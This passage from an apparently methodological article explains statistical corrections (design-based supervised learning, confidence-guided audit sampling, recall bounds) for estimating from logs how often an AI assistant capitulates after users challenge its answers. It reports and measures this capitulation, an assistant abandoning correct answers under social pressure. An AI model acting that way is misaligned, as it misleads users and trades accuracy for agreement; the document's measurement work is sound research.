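If annotators have a 1 in 38 chance of reading a turn, the formula multiplies the turn's prediction error by 38 when they read it and by 0 when they don't. Each error therefore counts once on average, so the prediction cancels out.

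A model's predictions make the estimate less noisy only when they differ between turns in a way that matches the human labels. If the model gives each of the 94,150 unflagged turns a 2% probability of being a challenge, the predictions add up to 1,883. Each turn that annotators read represents 37.66 unflagged turns. The 53 challenges they found therefore add 53 × 37.66 × 0.98, or 1,956, and the other 2,447 turns subtract 2,447 × 37.66 × 0.02, or 1,843. The total is 1,996, the same as in the audit table. If the model had predicted 50% for every turn, the three numbers would be 47,075, 998 and 46,077, and the total would still be 1,996.

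The method requires every turn to have a known, nonzero probability of selection, π. Auditing only flagged turns breaks this rule because missed challenges have no chance of being selected.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 labelling tasks. On misinformation, the language model's labels were 77.6% accurate. Shares calculated directly from those labels were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the truth only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the truth 96.2% of the time. Their typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction still removed the bias, but the estimates were barely more precise than those from human labels alone.

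The guarantees are weaker with few labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one dataset it did worse than using the expert labels alone. The paper estimated relationships between variables, which is harder than estimating a single share. A study of topics or languages would face the same difficulty.

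### Choosing turns by the detector's confidence

Human labels add little information on turns that the detector already labels correctly. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) therefore assigns annotators more of the texts where the model is likely to be wrong. The model labels each text and gives the probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, a second model is trained to estimate how often the first is wrong at each level of confidence. Annotators then read each text with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted error rate, and the final estimate weights each text by the inverse of that probability.

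In the example log, 49% of flagged turns and 2.1% of unflagged turns have the wrong label. The chance that annotators read a turn should be proportional to the square root of its group's error rate. The square roots are 0.70 and 0.146, so annotators should be about 4.8 times as likely to read a flagged turn as an unflagged one. If confidence scores help predict which labels are wrong, researchers could also vary this chance within each group. Gligorić and colleagues needed over 25% fewer human labels in studies of politeness, stance and media bias.

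This approach reduces the annotation needed only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Mixtral gave nearly all its feedback labels the top confidence rating, which would not have helped researchers choose which turns to annotate. Confident mistakes can also make the estimate vary widely, even though it remains unbiased. If a detector labels "You're a real geography expert" as praise with high confidence, annotators may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading it, and if they do, that one turn counts as 1,000 challenges. Researchers should therefore set a minimum chance of selection for every turn.

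*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested several corrections in studies that used language models to label text. Uncorrected labels produced false findings in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real effect, compared with the intended 5%. Confidence-guided sampling reduced this to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones. A researcher who can do a large audit may therefore gain little from the machine labels, at least for overall rates.

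### Changing how turns are labelled

Researchers can also prevent outcome leakage by hiding the assistant's next reply from the detector. In the earlier example, this would lower the observed capitulation rate from 31.6% to 12.7%. The remaining error would come from false positives and would still need an audit. The detector would also lose the user's later messages, which sometimes show whether "Are you sure?" expressed doubt.

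Human annotators, too, can label the user's turn first and see the reply only when they judge whether the assistant capitulated. They also shouldn't see the detector's label, which could sway them. Zhang and colleagues removed all machine labels before two annotators read 80 conversations.

If separate labellers mark the challenge and the capitulation, one misreading is less likely to affect both labels. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, fully independent labellers would give 11.7% instead of 59.0%. Two language models may still misread the same turns, so annotators should check both labels on the same exchanges and count how often both are wrong. The capitulation grader also needs a "no challenge" option.

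If a detector misses a larger share of hedged challenges than blunt ones, the overall capitulation rate can be corrected by weighting the rate for each kind by its share of all challenges. In the earlier example, the rates were 30% for blunt challenges and 10% for hedged ones. If an audit shows that half of all challenges are hedged, the overall rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, instead of the 25% in the detector's sample. This works only if the hedged challenges that the detector finds lead to capitulation as often as the ones it misses.

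### Bounds when no audit is possible

Without an audit, researchers can publish a range that covers every possible outcome for the missed challenges. If all flags are correct, the true capitulation rate lies between *rh* and *rh* + 1 − *r*, where *r* is recall and *h* is the observed capitulation rate. The lower bound applies if the assistant never gave in after a missed challenge, and the upper bound applies if it always did.

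| Lowest plausible recall | True rate if the observed rate is 25% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5% to 32.5% |
| 0.6 | 15% to 55% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% to 77.5% |

False positives widen the range of possible true rates. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the range would be 10% to 57%. Researchers can narrow it by making and stating a further assumption, such as that the assistant gives in after missed challenges at between half and twice the rate it does after detected ones. Under that assumption, with a recall of 0.6 and no false positives, the true rate is between 20% and 35%.

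These ranges still depend on a minimum recall, which researchers have to guess or estimate from another log. They also don't include sampling error, so researchers must add it.

### When annotators disagree

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so they cannot detect annotators' mistakes. When the turns being counted are rare, even a low rate of mistakes has a large effect. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1% of the ordinary unflagged turns as challenges but make no other errors. In the example log, this adds about 920 false challenges to the 2,000 that the detector missed, and the detector's measured recall falls from 60% to 51%.

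Annotators also miss things. In Zhang and colleagues' blind test, one annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most disagreements arose because one of them had missed a defect.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial solution. Annotators label an audit sample, and an expert then decides the label for a random part of it. The expert reviews more of the turns on which annotators disagree, but also some on which they agree, because annotators who agree may have missed the same sarcastic challenge. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the detector's. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative.

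The corrected count estimates the number the expert would get by labeling every turn under a given set of rules. If those rules count a bare "Are you sure?" as a challenge, the corrected count will include it. Where reasonable annotators would choose different rules, researchers can calculate the rate under each set and publish all the results.

### Logs that outsiders may not read

Outsiders can't audit a company's private logs. They can test its detector on WildChat if the company publishes the instructions and the model is available, but the error rates may differ on the company's own logs. The company could publish its own counts for the audit table above, separately for each kind of challenge, without releasing any conversations, though readers would still have to trust its annotators.

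Privacy rules may limit the company's own staff too. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic checked grades on conversations that users had shared as feedback. Users who send feedback may be more annoyed than others, or more likely to have challenged the assistant openly. Neither weighting nor design-based supervised learning can correct for this, because the chance that a given conversation enters the sample is unknown, and it is zero for users who never send feedback.
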